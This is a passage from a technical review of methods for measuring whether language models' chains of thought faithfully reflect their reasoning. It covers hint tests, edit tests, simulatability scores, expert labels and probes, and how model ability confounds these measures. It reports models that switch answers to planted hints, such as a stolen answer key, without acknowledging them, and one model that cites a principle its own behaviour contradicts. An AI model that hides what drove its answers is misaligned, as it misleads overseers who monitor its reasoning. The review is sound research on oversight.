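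High scores do not require self-knowledge either. Suppose that whenever a model rewrites a review to be positive, the new review really is positive. The label then flips whenever the model classifies the new review correctly, so the flip rate equals its accuracy on rewritten reviews. In the researchers' example, "dull, predictable" becomes "engaging, enjoyable". Any competent classifier would change its label after that edit, whichever model made it.

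Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the edits fell on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. This overlap also rose with model size. But when they prompted the model to list the decisive words before editing, the overlap was usually higher while the flip rate did not consistently improve. Edits can therefore look more like human reasoning without changing the model's decision more often.

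### Predicting the model's next answer

One control for this is to replace a model's explanation with one that another model wrote for the same answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) included this control in a test based on prediction. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar patient comes from the same medical dataset and differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.

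If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the fraction of the error removed:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30

A rise from 60% to 72% gives the same NSG, although the absolute gain is twice as large. The division matters when comparing models, because explanations can improve predictions only slightly when a model's answers are already easy to predict. It also makes the score unstable when the possible improvement is very small.

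Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. NSG rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in Gemma 3. The proprietary GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of capability. They note that earlier findings also conflict, and that Matton and colleagues found that faithfulness declines with scale.

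The share of cases in which an explanation misled all five predictors follows a similar pattern, falling from 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 7.4% for Qwen 3 32B but rising from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 7.8% for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal, but it did swerve when the men and women were swapped.

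The control shows that little of the score comes from anything only the model itself could report. In the three strongest models of each family, replacing the explanation with one from another family's model lowered NSG by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 from 35.0% to 33.2%. Explanations from other families therefore gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The difference is statistically clear in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues reasonably take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But they report it by family and only for strong models, so these figures don't show whether that knowledge grows with size, or whether the rise within Qwen 3 reflects better general explanations.

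Consistency also affects NSG. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. By sampling repeatedly, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could raise NSG only to 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' measured scores were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen reached 46% of its maximum and Gemma 38%. If small models are less consistent than large ones, steadier answers could explain part of a rise in NSG with size.

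### Admitting the influence of a hint

Hint tests more directly address the worry that a model might conceal something. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 300 questions from MMLU and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong option. Five of the hints each attribute that option to a different source: a Stanford professor, the model's supposed answer in an earlier conversation, a metadata tag, the grading system or a stolen answer key. The sixth only moves the option to the top of the list, and Young leaves it out of the main scores.

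The score includes only cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for the answer. For comparison, Young used a second pipeline that searches for telltale phrases and passes unclear cases to three other models. Some of the tested models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table gives two sizes.

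| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Correct without hint | Hint acknowledged, Sonnet | Hint acknowledged, pipeline | Cases scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B | 37B | 90.9% | 89.9% | 97.6% | 899 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196B | 11B | 87.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% | 750 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 37B | 86.9% | 74.8% | 94.8% | 1,193 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230B | 10B | 86.8% | 73.1% | 91.2% | 554 |
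| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 5.1B | 85.0% | 84.9% | 94.7% | 769 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 84.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% | 1,308 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 32B | 79.0% | 56.3% | 66.5% | 982 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32B | 32B | 73.3% | 81.0% | 71.9% | 997 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21B | 3B | 72.5% | 62.8% | 75.1% | 900 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 9B | 72.4% | 60.9% | 67.4% | 732 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 71.8% | 39.7% | 37.1% | 612 |
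| OLMo-3-7B | 7B | 7B | 67.7% | 56.9% | 80.2% | 580 |

Young fitted a line to the rate of acknowledgement against the logarithm of active parameters, found an R² of 0.07, and concludes that training matters more than size. The numbers in the table for the eleven models of known size give the same R², but using total parameters instead raises it to about 0.55, a figure Young does not report. Total parameters may also be a reasonable measure of size, since all of them can store knowledge even if few are active at once. The absence of a trend therefore depends on counting only active parameters.

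Acknowledgement also rises with accuracy. Across the 12 models, their correlation is about 0.69 with Sonnet's judgements and 0.75 with the pipeline's. With so few models, both estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The models also come from nine developers with different training methods, and the largest are mostly recent. Still, the data do not show that hint tests are unaffected by ability.

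### The choice of classifier

The two OLMo models come from one developer, so they give a cleaner comparison of sizes than the whole set. Acknowledgement rises from 56.9% in the smaller model to 81.0% in the larger when Sonnet is the classifier, but falls from 80.2% to 71.9% when the pipeline is. Both classifiers were applied to the same answers and chains, so the difference in trend comes only from the choice of classifier.

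*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines this problem with the same 10,276 cases. The overall rate was 74.4% when searching for phrases alone, 82.6% with the full pipeline and 69.7% with Sonnet. The gap was widest for the professor hint, at 97.3% for the pipeline and 53.9% for Sonnet. In 883 of the professor-hint cases only the pipeline found an acknowledgement, and in 2 only Sonnet did. The pipeline mostly accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet was told to check whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

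In the companion paper, the ranking of models changes with the classifier, although *Lie to Me* describes it as stable. The pipeline ranks Qwen3.5-27B first and Sonnet ranks it seventh, and the rank correlation over all 12 models is only 0.67. Neither classifier is simply wrong, because mentioning a hint is different from giving it as a reason. A model that discusses every part of the prompt will do well with a classifier that counts mentions, while a model that states its reasons clearly will do better with a judge that looks for dependence on the hint.

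The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93.0% of the traces and 0.0% of the answers.

### Different questions for different models

Even with a perfect classifier, a hint test would compare models on different questions, because a question counts only if the model switched its answer to the hinted one. A model that can answer a question correctly should tend to reject a wrong hint, so a strong model should switch mainly on questions that are hard for it. More of the questions will be hard for a weaker model, including some that the strong model answers easily and that therefore don't count toward the strong model's score.

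In a hypothetical example, two models both acknowledge a hint that changed their answer 90% of the time on graduate-level questions and 50% of the time on school-level ones. If 80% of the strong model's scored cases are graduate-level, its overall rate is 82%. If 30% of the weak model's scored cases are graduate-level, its overall rate is 62%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. If both models acknowledged hints less often on the harder questions, the weak model would have the higher rate.

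Young does not measure how difficult the scored questions were for each model, so the size of this effect in his data is unknown. The more accurate models did not switch to the hinted answer less often overall. Qwen3.5-27B switched in 44.6% of its hinted runs, the highest rate of any model. Some of the hints were very direct, and a model told to use a leaked answer key may do so even on a question that is easy for it. Selection by difficulty is probably weaker for such hints than for a professor's opinion.

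The mix of hints also varies between models, which could affect their overall rates. Across all models, Sonnet found that they acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of the cases with the stolen answer key, 53.9% with the professor and 35.5% with the supposed earlier conversation. Two models could acknowledge each kind of hint equally often and still get different overall rates if one yields mostly to answer keys and the other mostly to professors.

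Some scored answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. Any added text can move an uncertain model to another option, sometimes the hinted one. Suppose irrelevant text would move 3% of answers to the hinted option, and the test records a move in 25% of runs. Then 12% of the scored cases would have nothing to do with the hint, and a chain that rightly omits it would count as unfaithful. This would mostly lower the scores of models that are often uncertain. A second run with irrelevant text in place of the hint would measure how often this happens, but Young's procedure doesn't include one.

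Mayne and colleagues also expect fewer models to follow planted hints as models improve, which would leave fewer cases to score. They call this problem the vanishing signal. Young's rates suggest that many open models still follow blunt hints. But when a model rarely follows a hint, the score describes only the unusual questions on which it did.

### Omitting a hint without misdescribing the reasoning

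A chain that doesn't mention a hint may also be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava base this distinction on the idea that a chain compresses a computation spread over the whole network into a short text, and so must leave things out. They claim that missing hint words cannot prove unfaithfulness, not that all chains are faithful.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava gave models a larger inference budget in the form of more attempts, not longer chains. They sampled 128 chains per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k such chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint, faithful@k came close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at 16 chains, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in black squares that marked the suggested option, it barely rose for these models as k increased.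 For Qwen 3 32B, a larger model trained to reason, it rose under all three hints.

The researchers take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness, but faithful@k can never fall as k grows. If each chain mentions the hint with probability p, independently of the others, then

faithful@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.13, the formula gives 0.89 at 16 chains, so Gemma's result is what we would expect from a model that omits the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that occasional, random honesty would produce similar growth under every hint. But with p = 0.001, the formula gives less than 0.02 at 16 chains, so a low rate of mention is enough to explain the flat curves. The measure shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but it doesn't explain why Gemma usually doesn't do so.

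Their causal evidence is stronger. They took chains that models had written under a hint without mentioning it, and appended them to the same questions with the hint removed. With the professor hint, these chains raised the probability of the hinted answer for every small model and task. The text therefore carried part of the hint's influence, as Macar and colleagues also found, and was not merely a justification added afterwards. This shows that the answer depended on the text, but not that the text described the hint's influence correctly. The same limitation applies to their edit test, in which replacing such chains with an ellipsis often changed the answer.

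Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that their automatic judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. It flagged only 31% of the chains that human annotators marked as mentioning the hint, and only 36% of the chains it flagged had been marked that way. Their conclusions held when they repeated the edit tests on chains with no hint words, but the estimates of how often models mention a hint remain doubtful.

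If models omit things partly to be brief, a model that writes fuller chains could score better on a hint test even if what it includes is no more accurate. But length alone does not explain the differences between Young's models. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest chains, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and ranked tenth in acknowledgement according to Sonnet, while GPT-OSS-120B ranked second with a median of 951.

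## Whether the scores detect unfaithful reasoning once correctness is held fixed

A score that varies with ability across models could still help judge single chains of thought. Bentham and colleagues compared scores with accuracy over whole benchmarks, and these averages cannot show whether the chains that score badly are the unfaithful ones. Testing this requires chains that have been labelled faithful or unfaithful without using the score. Researchers can then compare scores only among chains that led to correct answers, or only among those that led to wrong ones, so that correctness cannot explain any difference.

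### Labels from expert readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected labels of this kind in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They took 100 questions each from LogiQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA, and 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions with a chain of thought.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so two experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. They called a chain post-hoc if, for instance, it argued at length for one option and ignored the others. They called it spurious if its steps did not lead to the answer, most often because the model had skipped some. They had instructions to judge whether the chain reflected the model's reasoning, not whether the answer was right. Each expert labelled the chains alone. They then discussed disagreements and doubtful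 cases, checked each other's labels, and discarded chains they could not agree on.

After the two experts discussed their disagreements, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the domain. These figures therefore do not measure how often two independent readers would agree.

The published examples also raise doubts about what the labels measure. In one, a model correctly chose "Goetz" as the surname of a man named Bernie who became notorious in New York in the 1980s, but supported the choice with an invented subway incident in which a woman bit a man. The experts understandably distrusted this chain. In another, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it was never an abbreviation. The experts marked this chain unfaithful for reversing earlier reasoning without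 explanation, though it contains no obvious reversal. In both cases they judged the text's coherence, which is only indirect evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Accuracy and the share of unfaithful chains

Shen and colleagues report that the more accurate model is not always the more faithful one. On AQuA, Qwen answered 88.6% of questions correctly and Llama 75.3%, but the experts judged 26% of Qwen's chains unfaithful and 22% of Llama's. With at most 100 chains per model, this four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

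Their counts for all models and domains are more informative.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Shen and colleagues emphasise how often correctness and faithfulness diverge, and they call the association weak (correlation 0.286). Still, chains that led to a wrong answer were more than twice as likely to be unfaithful as chains that led to a correct one, so a detector could appear to find unfaithful reasoning when it is mostly finding mistakes.

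They also tested eleven methods for detecting unfaithful chains, including several edit tests, and measured each one's agreement with the experts. Mean kappa across the sixteen combinations of model and domain was only 0.06 for early answering, 0.09 for removing steps and 0.20 for adding mistakes. A language model prompted to judge the whole chain agreed with the experts much more closely, with kappa between 0.30 and 0.67 on LogiQA and AQuA.

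Answer tracing, which follows the probability of the final answer as the chain grows, had a negative kappa in seven of the eight combinations where Shen and colleagues could compute it. These negative values are not enough to show that the score is inverted, because the study's random baseline classifier also had a negative kappa in all eight. The baseline averaged −0.13, against −0.10 for answer tracing, although random guesses should average about zero.

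### The step-removal score

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, provide one. They used a later release of the benchmark, with 1,303 fully labelled chains, and concentrated on a step-removal score that the release includes for Llama and Qwen. For a chain with T steps and final answer a,

step-removal score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | whole chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

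where the sum runs over the steps. Suppose a model gives option D in the television question a probability of 0.95 after its whole chain. Without the first figure the probability is 0.93, without the second it is 0.90, and without the multiplication it is 0.50. The score is then (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.45)/3 ≈ 0.17. A higher score means that the answer depends more on the steps, and the usual interpretation is that the chain is more faithful.

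If that interpretation is right, unfaithful chains should have lower scores. Angdembay and colleagues tested this by computing the AUROC of a low score as a sign of unfaithfulness, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing. The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389), which means that an unfaithful chain scored higher than a faithful one in about two out of three comparisons.

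A detector that used only whether the answer was wrong had an AUROC of 0.696. It serves as a baseline for the other scores, though it isn't usable in practice because it requires the correct answer. No score based on editing or analysing the chain exceeded this baseline, even when the researchers reversed the score's direction. They then repeated the analysis separately for correct and wrong answers.

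| Sign of unfaithfulness | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Low step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Many steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Many unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Prompted judge, same chains | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Prompted judge, all labelled chains | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The first five rows cover 633 chains, 363 with correct answers and 270 with wrong ones. The count of unsupported steps comes from a small language model that checks whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. This count seems to work for correct answers, but mainly because longer chains contain more steps of every kind. The proportion of unsupported steps was no better than chance.

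Among wrong answers, the step-removal score does not detectably distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning, although its interval (0.402 to 0.538) is compatible with a modest effect. Among correct answers, the score's relationship to faithfulness is reversed, even more clearly than across all answers, so correctness cannot fully explain the reversal.

### Why the score points the wrong way

The average scores show where the inversion comes from.

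| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Three of the four groups have similar average scores. The fourth, faithful chains with correct answers, averages much lower. The step-removal score therefore rates chains as least faithful when the model apparently reasoned well and answered correctly.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which truly solved the problem can re-derive a deleted step, as described earlier, so its answer hardly changes. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* supports this with the finding that models can recall correct information from the question when the chain leaves it out. The remaining text can also supply what was deleted. Deleting the sentence that multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 removes very little information if a later sentence still mentions 7.2%.

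Their explanation for the unfaithful chains' scores is less convincing. They propose that a rationalisation is tightly coupled to an answer chosen in advance, and so cannot recover when a step is removed. But if the model had already chosen its answer, editing the text should not change it, as the edit tests themselves assume. The high scores of unfaithful chains with correct answers fit better with a model whose answer was uncertain beforehand and depended on the text.

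Uncertainty also raises the score directly, because the formula uses changes in probability. If deleting a step cuts the odds of the answer to a third of their original value, an answer that had 99% probability falls to 97%, while one that had 60% falls to 33%. The same change in odds adds about fourteen times as much to the score in the less certain case.

Question difficulty could therefore produce the inversion even among correct answers. Suppose 5 of 100 correct answers to easy questions have unfaithful chains, as do 15 of 50 correct answers to hard questions. Every easy chain scores 0.2 and every hard chain 0.4, so the score is unrelated to faithfulness within either group. The unfaithful chains still average 0.35 and the faithful ones 0.25, and the AUROC is 0.26.

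The real data may contain such a pattern, since Shen and colleagues found unfaithful chains on 18% of easy LogiQA questions and 38% of hard ones. Angdembay and colleagues did not hold difficulty fixed in this comparison, and a model that answers correctly may have been nearly certain or may have guessed well. Their result is good evidence that a low step-removal score should not count as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but it does not establish how faithfulness affects the score.

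### A judge that reads the chain

The prompted judge was the only method that detected unfaithful reasoning better than the wrongness of the answer alone. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer, and had it rate unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. On all labelled chains, the judge scored 0.782, compared with 0.703 for wrongness alone.

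The judge's ratings also partly tracked correctness, predicting whether an answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.684. With correctness held fixed, the judge still did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Biomedical questions explain only a little of this drop. They made up 29% of the wrong answers and 1.5% of the correct ones, but excluding them only reduced the drop from 0.15 to 0.14. The AUROC fell from 0.905 on correct answers to 0.880 on wrong ones for algebra, and from 0.799 to 0.624 for LogiQA.

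The comparison between the judge and the edit tests is not entirely fair. The experts based their labels on visible faults in the text, and the judge had instructions to look for much the same ones, such as steps that do not support the answer. Two readers with similar instructions can agree without either knowing how the model reached its answer. An edit test measures something readers cannot see, so some disagreement with their labels is expected. The judge's high score shows that a cheap model can imitate the experts fairly well, but whether it detects unfaithful reasoning depends on whether the experts detected it.

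### How far the labels can be trusted

The experts may have known which answers were correct and judged those chains more leniently. Angdembay and colleagues concede that this could explain part of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness. They reply that the results barely change when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness instead of its four-way code, which combines correctness with faithfulness. That reply is weak, because the same experts supplied both and the two agree on 95.7% of chains. A better defence is that a general leniency toward correct answers would affect all the chains with correct answers, so it could not by itself reverse the order of scores within that group.

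The labels have also changed over time. In the counts that Shen and colleagues published, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, and those counts give an AUROC of only 0.64 for predicting unfaithfulness from wrong answers alone. In the later release that Angdembay and colleagues used, the share was 69%, and the number of unfaithful chains with correct answers had fallen from 185 to 107. The older labels are no longer available, so nobody can check whether the step-removal score was also inverted under them.

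That group matters most for the inversion among correct answers, but only 74 of its chains have step-removal scores (26 from Llama and 48 from Qwen). The result also differs between the two models, with an AUROC over all answers of 0.43 for one and 0.29 for the other. The release does not include the code that produced the scores. Angdembay and colleagues rebuilt the procedure from its description, and their scores for 30 chains correlated with the published ones at 0.71, which is close but not a full reproduction.

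The documentation had also swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have attributed the inversion to the wrong group. Angdembay and colleagues found the error by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the maintainers corrected it in July 2026.

The step-removal results come from two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both from 2024. The release includes no such scores for GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. More capable models can presumably restore deleted steps more often, which might strengthen the inversion. But their answers might also change so rarely that the score could no longer distinguish between chains.

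### A replication with hints

Angdembay and colleagues created a second set of labels by experiment to avoid relying on expert readers. Llama and Qwen first answered maths problems without a hint. When a model failed, the researchers asked again and added "I think the answer is", followed by the correct answer and an expression of doubt. If the model then gave that answer without mentioning the hint, they labelled the chain hint-induced. The comparison chains came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so all the chains in both groups ended in correct answers.

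On the multiple-choice problems, the step-removal score was again inverted and tended to rate the hint-induced chains as more faithful. Its AUROC for detecting these chains was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, below the chance level of 0.5. With a differently worded hint, which attributed the answer to an answer key, the AUROCs were 0.390 and 0.270.

But the comparison chains come from problems the model could solve, while the hint-induced chains come from problems it had just failed. A model should be more certain on problems it can solve and depend less on its reasoning steps, so the score would probably be inverted even if the hint had no effect on how faithful the chains were. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as confirming their explanation rather than as independent evidence that the score is inversely related to faithfulness.

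The hint may also have had less influence than the labels imply. Given another attempt without a hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems its hint-induced chains came from. On many of these problems, it could have reached the correct answer the second time without relying on the hint, so a chain that did not mention the hint could have been complete and accurate. Only a quarter of Llama's problems, 47 of 185, remained unsolved after two further attempts. Repeating the step-removal test on these alone would give cleaner labels, though the comparison group would still consist of easier problems.

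### Signs inside the model

A model's internal activity might show which wrong answers came from faithful reasoning, even if the text does not. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on the activity of Llama and Qwen at the end of each chain of thought. A probe separated faithful from unfaithful chains among Llama's wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.67 on held-out chains, and a probe for Qwen's correct answers reached 0.70. The probes gave no reliable result for Llama's correct answers or Qwen's wrong ones, and a probe trained on correct answers did not work on wrong ones, or vice versa.

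On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's ratings were almost unrelated to the judge's, and averaging the two raised the AUROC from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70. This suggests that the model's activity contains information about the experts' labels that the judge's ratings lack. However, this result comes from only 144 chains, and the activity could reflect the model's uncertainty rather than its faithfulness.

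Researchers often produce unfaithful chains by giving a model the correct answer and telling it to write a convincing justification. Probes could distinguish these justifications from real solutions in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tried. But when tested against the experts' labels, the probes from Llama and Qwen did no better than chance. Probes trained on Llama's hint-induced chains transferred only weakly to its wrong answers (average AUROC 0.62), and those trained on Qwen's maths problems did not transfer. A detector that works on justifications written on request may therefore fail on the chains that readers find unfaithful in ordinary use.

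### Two explanations for the same answer

A cleaner way to hold correctness fixed is to keep the question, model and answer the same and vary only the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) by changing the facts available to a model. One of their examples asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The answer is yes whether the prompt states that Khan had seven children or eleven, but an explanation that cites seven children fits only a model given the first prompt.

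They call a score diagnostic to the extent that it rates the fitting explanation above the other one. Guessing would pick the fitting explanation in half the pairs. In an early preprint, they tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that combine several facts. The table summarises the eight results for each edit test, using scores based on changes in probability.

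| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.286 | 0.752 | 0.46 | 2 of 8 |
| Filler tokens | 0.266 | 0.824 | 0.49 | 4 of 8 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 | 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.55 | 8 of 8 |

Early answering did well for Qwen on fact-checking but was worse than guessing in most other cases. Only paraphrasing was consistently above 0.5, and only slightly. On questions that combine several facts, such as the one about Khan, no test was significantly better than guessing. According to the abstract of a later version, filler tokens was the best method overall, so the ranking of the tests seems to depend on details of the experiment.

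The paraphrasing test also differs from the others in scoring a stable answer, rather than a changed one, as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava left the altered fact in the prompt, so a model could still recover that fact after they removed or replaced the explanation. If a model's answer is harder to change when the explanation agrees with the facts available to it, paraphrasing will tend to succeed and the removal tests will tend to fail. This would be the effect that Angdembay and colleagues propose for faithful chains with correct answers.

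The results for larger models fit this idea on one task, counting objects. As Qwen 2.5 grew from 7 to 32 and then 72 billion parameters, the score for filler tokens fell from 0.330 to 0.195 and then 0.084, while the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.847 and then 0.936. A score of 0.084 means the fitting explanation scored higher in only about one pair in twelve, which is far from random. On analogies, however, the paraphrasing score fell from 0.711 to 0.396, and Zaman and Srivastava found no general trend with size. The analogy results deserve less weight, since a check with the smaller models found that the supposedly faithful explanation was the more probable one in fewer than half the pairs. The models may not have accepted the new facts, which contradicted well-known ones such as which city is a country's capital.

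Scores that record only whether the answer changed did much worse in this test. With Qwen 7B, early answering fell to between 0.01 and 0.08 on the four tasks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that probabilities make better scores. Much of the gap is probably because both explanations in a pair usually get the same result, and a tie does not count as a success. Even so, a yes-or-no score that gives both explanations the same result cannot help anyone choose between them, and the agreement score is of this type.

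The tested models did not write most of the explanations, which is still a weakness in the design. When Qwen 7B wrote its own, in at most 100 tokens, the four tests scored between 0.47 and 0.58. But these explanations often did not mention the altered fact, so it is unclear whether the tests failed or the pairs no longer differed in faithfulness.

Angdembay and colleagues also cite below-chance results on other constructed labels. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) reports AUROCs under 0.5 for related tests that alter the chain. Labels from expert readers, planted hints and altered facts have different faults, but none of them gives much support to the assumption that a chain is more faithful when removing part of it changes the answer.

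## How to compare models without mistaking ability for faithfulness

A reader raised the problem of ability as soon as the edit tests appeared. On 18 July 2023, Sam Bowman and other researchers posted a summary of Lanham and colleagues' findings on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. The reader asked in a comment whether task performance confounded the experiments on model size. They suggested plotting faithfulness against performance for each size, with one point per dataset, and using the correlation as a score that accounts for performance.

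Bowman, a co-author of the work, agreed about the problem but warned that the measure "gets noisier with better performance", so even this plot would become unreliable at some point. He saw the difficulty mostly as a reason to study scale with other metrics or tasks, and thought repeating the mistakes test across model sizes would help. The correlation would not have solved the problem, because it shows how closely the score follows accuracy within one model, but not how high the score is at a given accuracy. Two models could have the same correlation even if one scored 20 points higher at every level of accuracy.

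Another comment proposed comparing models of different sizes at the same loss by using checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and a large model early in training can have the same loss as a small one that has finished. Bowman thought this made sense but asked why it mattered. He argued that in almost every context relevant to safety, people care about scale only as a stand-in for the best performance they can get.

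### When to adjust for accuracy

Whether to remove the effect of ability depends on which of these causal paths a researcher wants to study:

model size → ability without written steps → reliance on the steps → edit-test score

training → honesty about the reasoning

Training also changes ability, which affects the score directly because correct answers to the same question match. Model size may affect the score in another way too. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues found that answers forced partway through the chain caught up with the probes' predictions as model size increased. They suspect that the forced format is unnatural for the models. If larger models handle an interrupted chain better, their answers will match more often for that reason as well.

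Young's hint tests offer some evidence that training affects honesty separately from ability. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have the same number of parameters, but QwQ acknowledged hints about 25 points less often, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size cannot explain this gap, and QwQ was the more accurate model. Training is the most likely explanation, but the size of its effect is doubtful because the gap was only about five points with the other classifier.

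Suppose a company trains the same base model in two ways and wants to know which version relies more on its chain of thought when it needs one. If one method also makes the model better at answering without a chain, that version's raw score will show less reliance. The company should adjust for accuracy without a chain to separate differences in reliance from differences in ability.

An overseer who plans to monitor a large model by reading its chains of thought needs to know how often the model could do the work without them. Adjusting for accuracy would hide much of the answer, so it is better to use the raw score on the tasks the model will perform. These tasks may be harder than today's benchmarks because, as one reply in the forum exchange pointed out, people give better models harder work.

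### The bias from selecting correct answers

A simple way to adjust for accuracy is to compare only correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues split their results by correctness to find out whether a score distinguished faithful chains from unfaithful ones. Using the same split to compare models can create a spurious difference, because the models get different questions right.

Two hypothetical models each answer 50 easy and 50 hard questions. For both, removing the chain of thought changes 10% of the answers to easy questions and 60% of the answers to hard ones, whether or not the original answer was right. This changes 35% of each model's answers overall. With the chain, the weak model gets 45 easy and 10 hard questions right, and the strong model gets 50 easy and 40 hard ones right. Among these correct answers, removing the chain changes 19% of the weak model's and 32% of the strong model's.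 The strong model appears to rely more on its chain only because a larger share of its correct answers are to hard questions.

Two models can still differ in their ability to answer without a chain of thought when they are compared only on questions that both answer correctly. The stronger model may need no steps for questions that the weaker model can solve only by writing out the steps.

Other filters can have similar effects. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* kept only chains with at least four steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason, this removed many questions from the easy MMLU subjects, which changed the mix of difficulty. The model gave a wrong answer after only 2.7% of the errors inserted into its MMLU chains, far less often than Gemma 2 9B, though it was less accurate (52.4%). Training to reason is a plausible cause of this difference, but the filter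 makes the size of the difference uncertain.

### Matching models question by question

A more direct control is to compare two models only on questions that are equally hard for both without written steps. Each model might answer every question 20 times without a chain, with any answer options shuffled between attempts so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for knowledge. The researcher then runs the edit test on the questions that both models solve about equally often. Unlike chance-corrected agreement, this method accounts for each question's difficulty. It also avoids dividing by the letter-repeat rate, a step that would bring accuracy back into the score.

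In this invented example, a small and a large model each answer 1,000 questions, and the researcher counts how many answers change when the chain of thought is removed.

| Who can solve the questions without steps | Questions | Changed, small model | Changed, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 400 | 20 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Only the large model | 300 | 210 (70%) | 15 (5%) |
| Neither model | 300 | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
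| All questions | 1,000 | 470 (47%) | 275 (27.5%) |

The raw gap of 19.5 points comes entirely from the 300 questions that only the large model can solve without a chain, and it disappears on the questions that neither model can solve without one. The researcher could conclude that the large model shows no sign of using its chain less when it needs one, but with 300 questions, the true difference could be about six points in either direction.

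The result would not show that the models are equally faithful, since both could depend on text that misdescribes their reasoning. It also would not show that they are equally easy to oversee, because the large model can still answer 300 more questions without its chain of thought.

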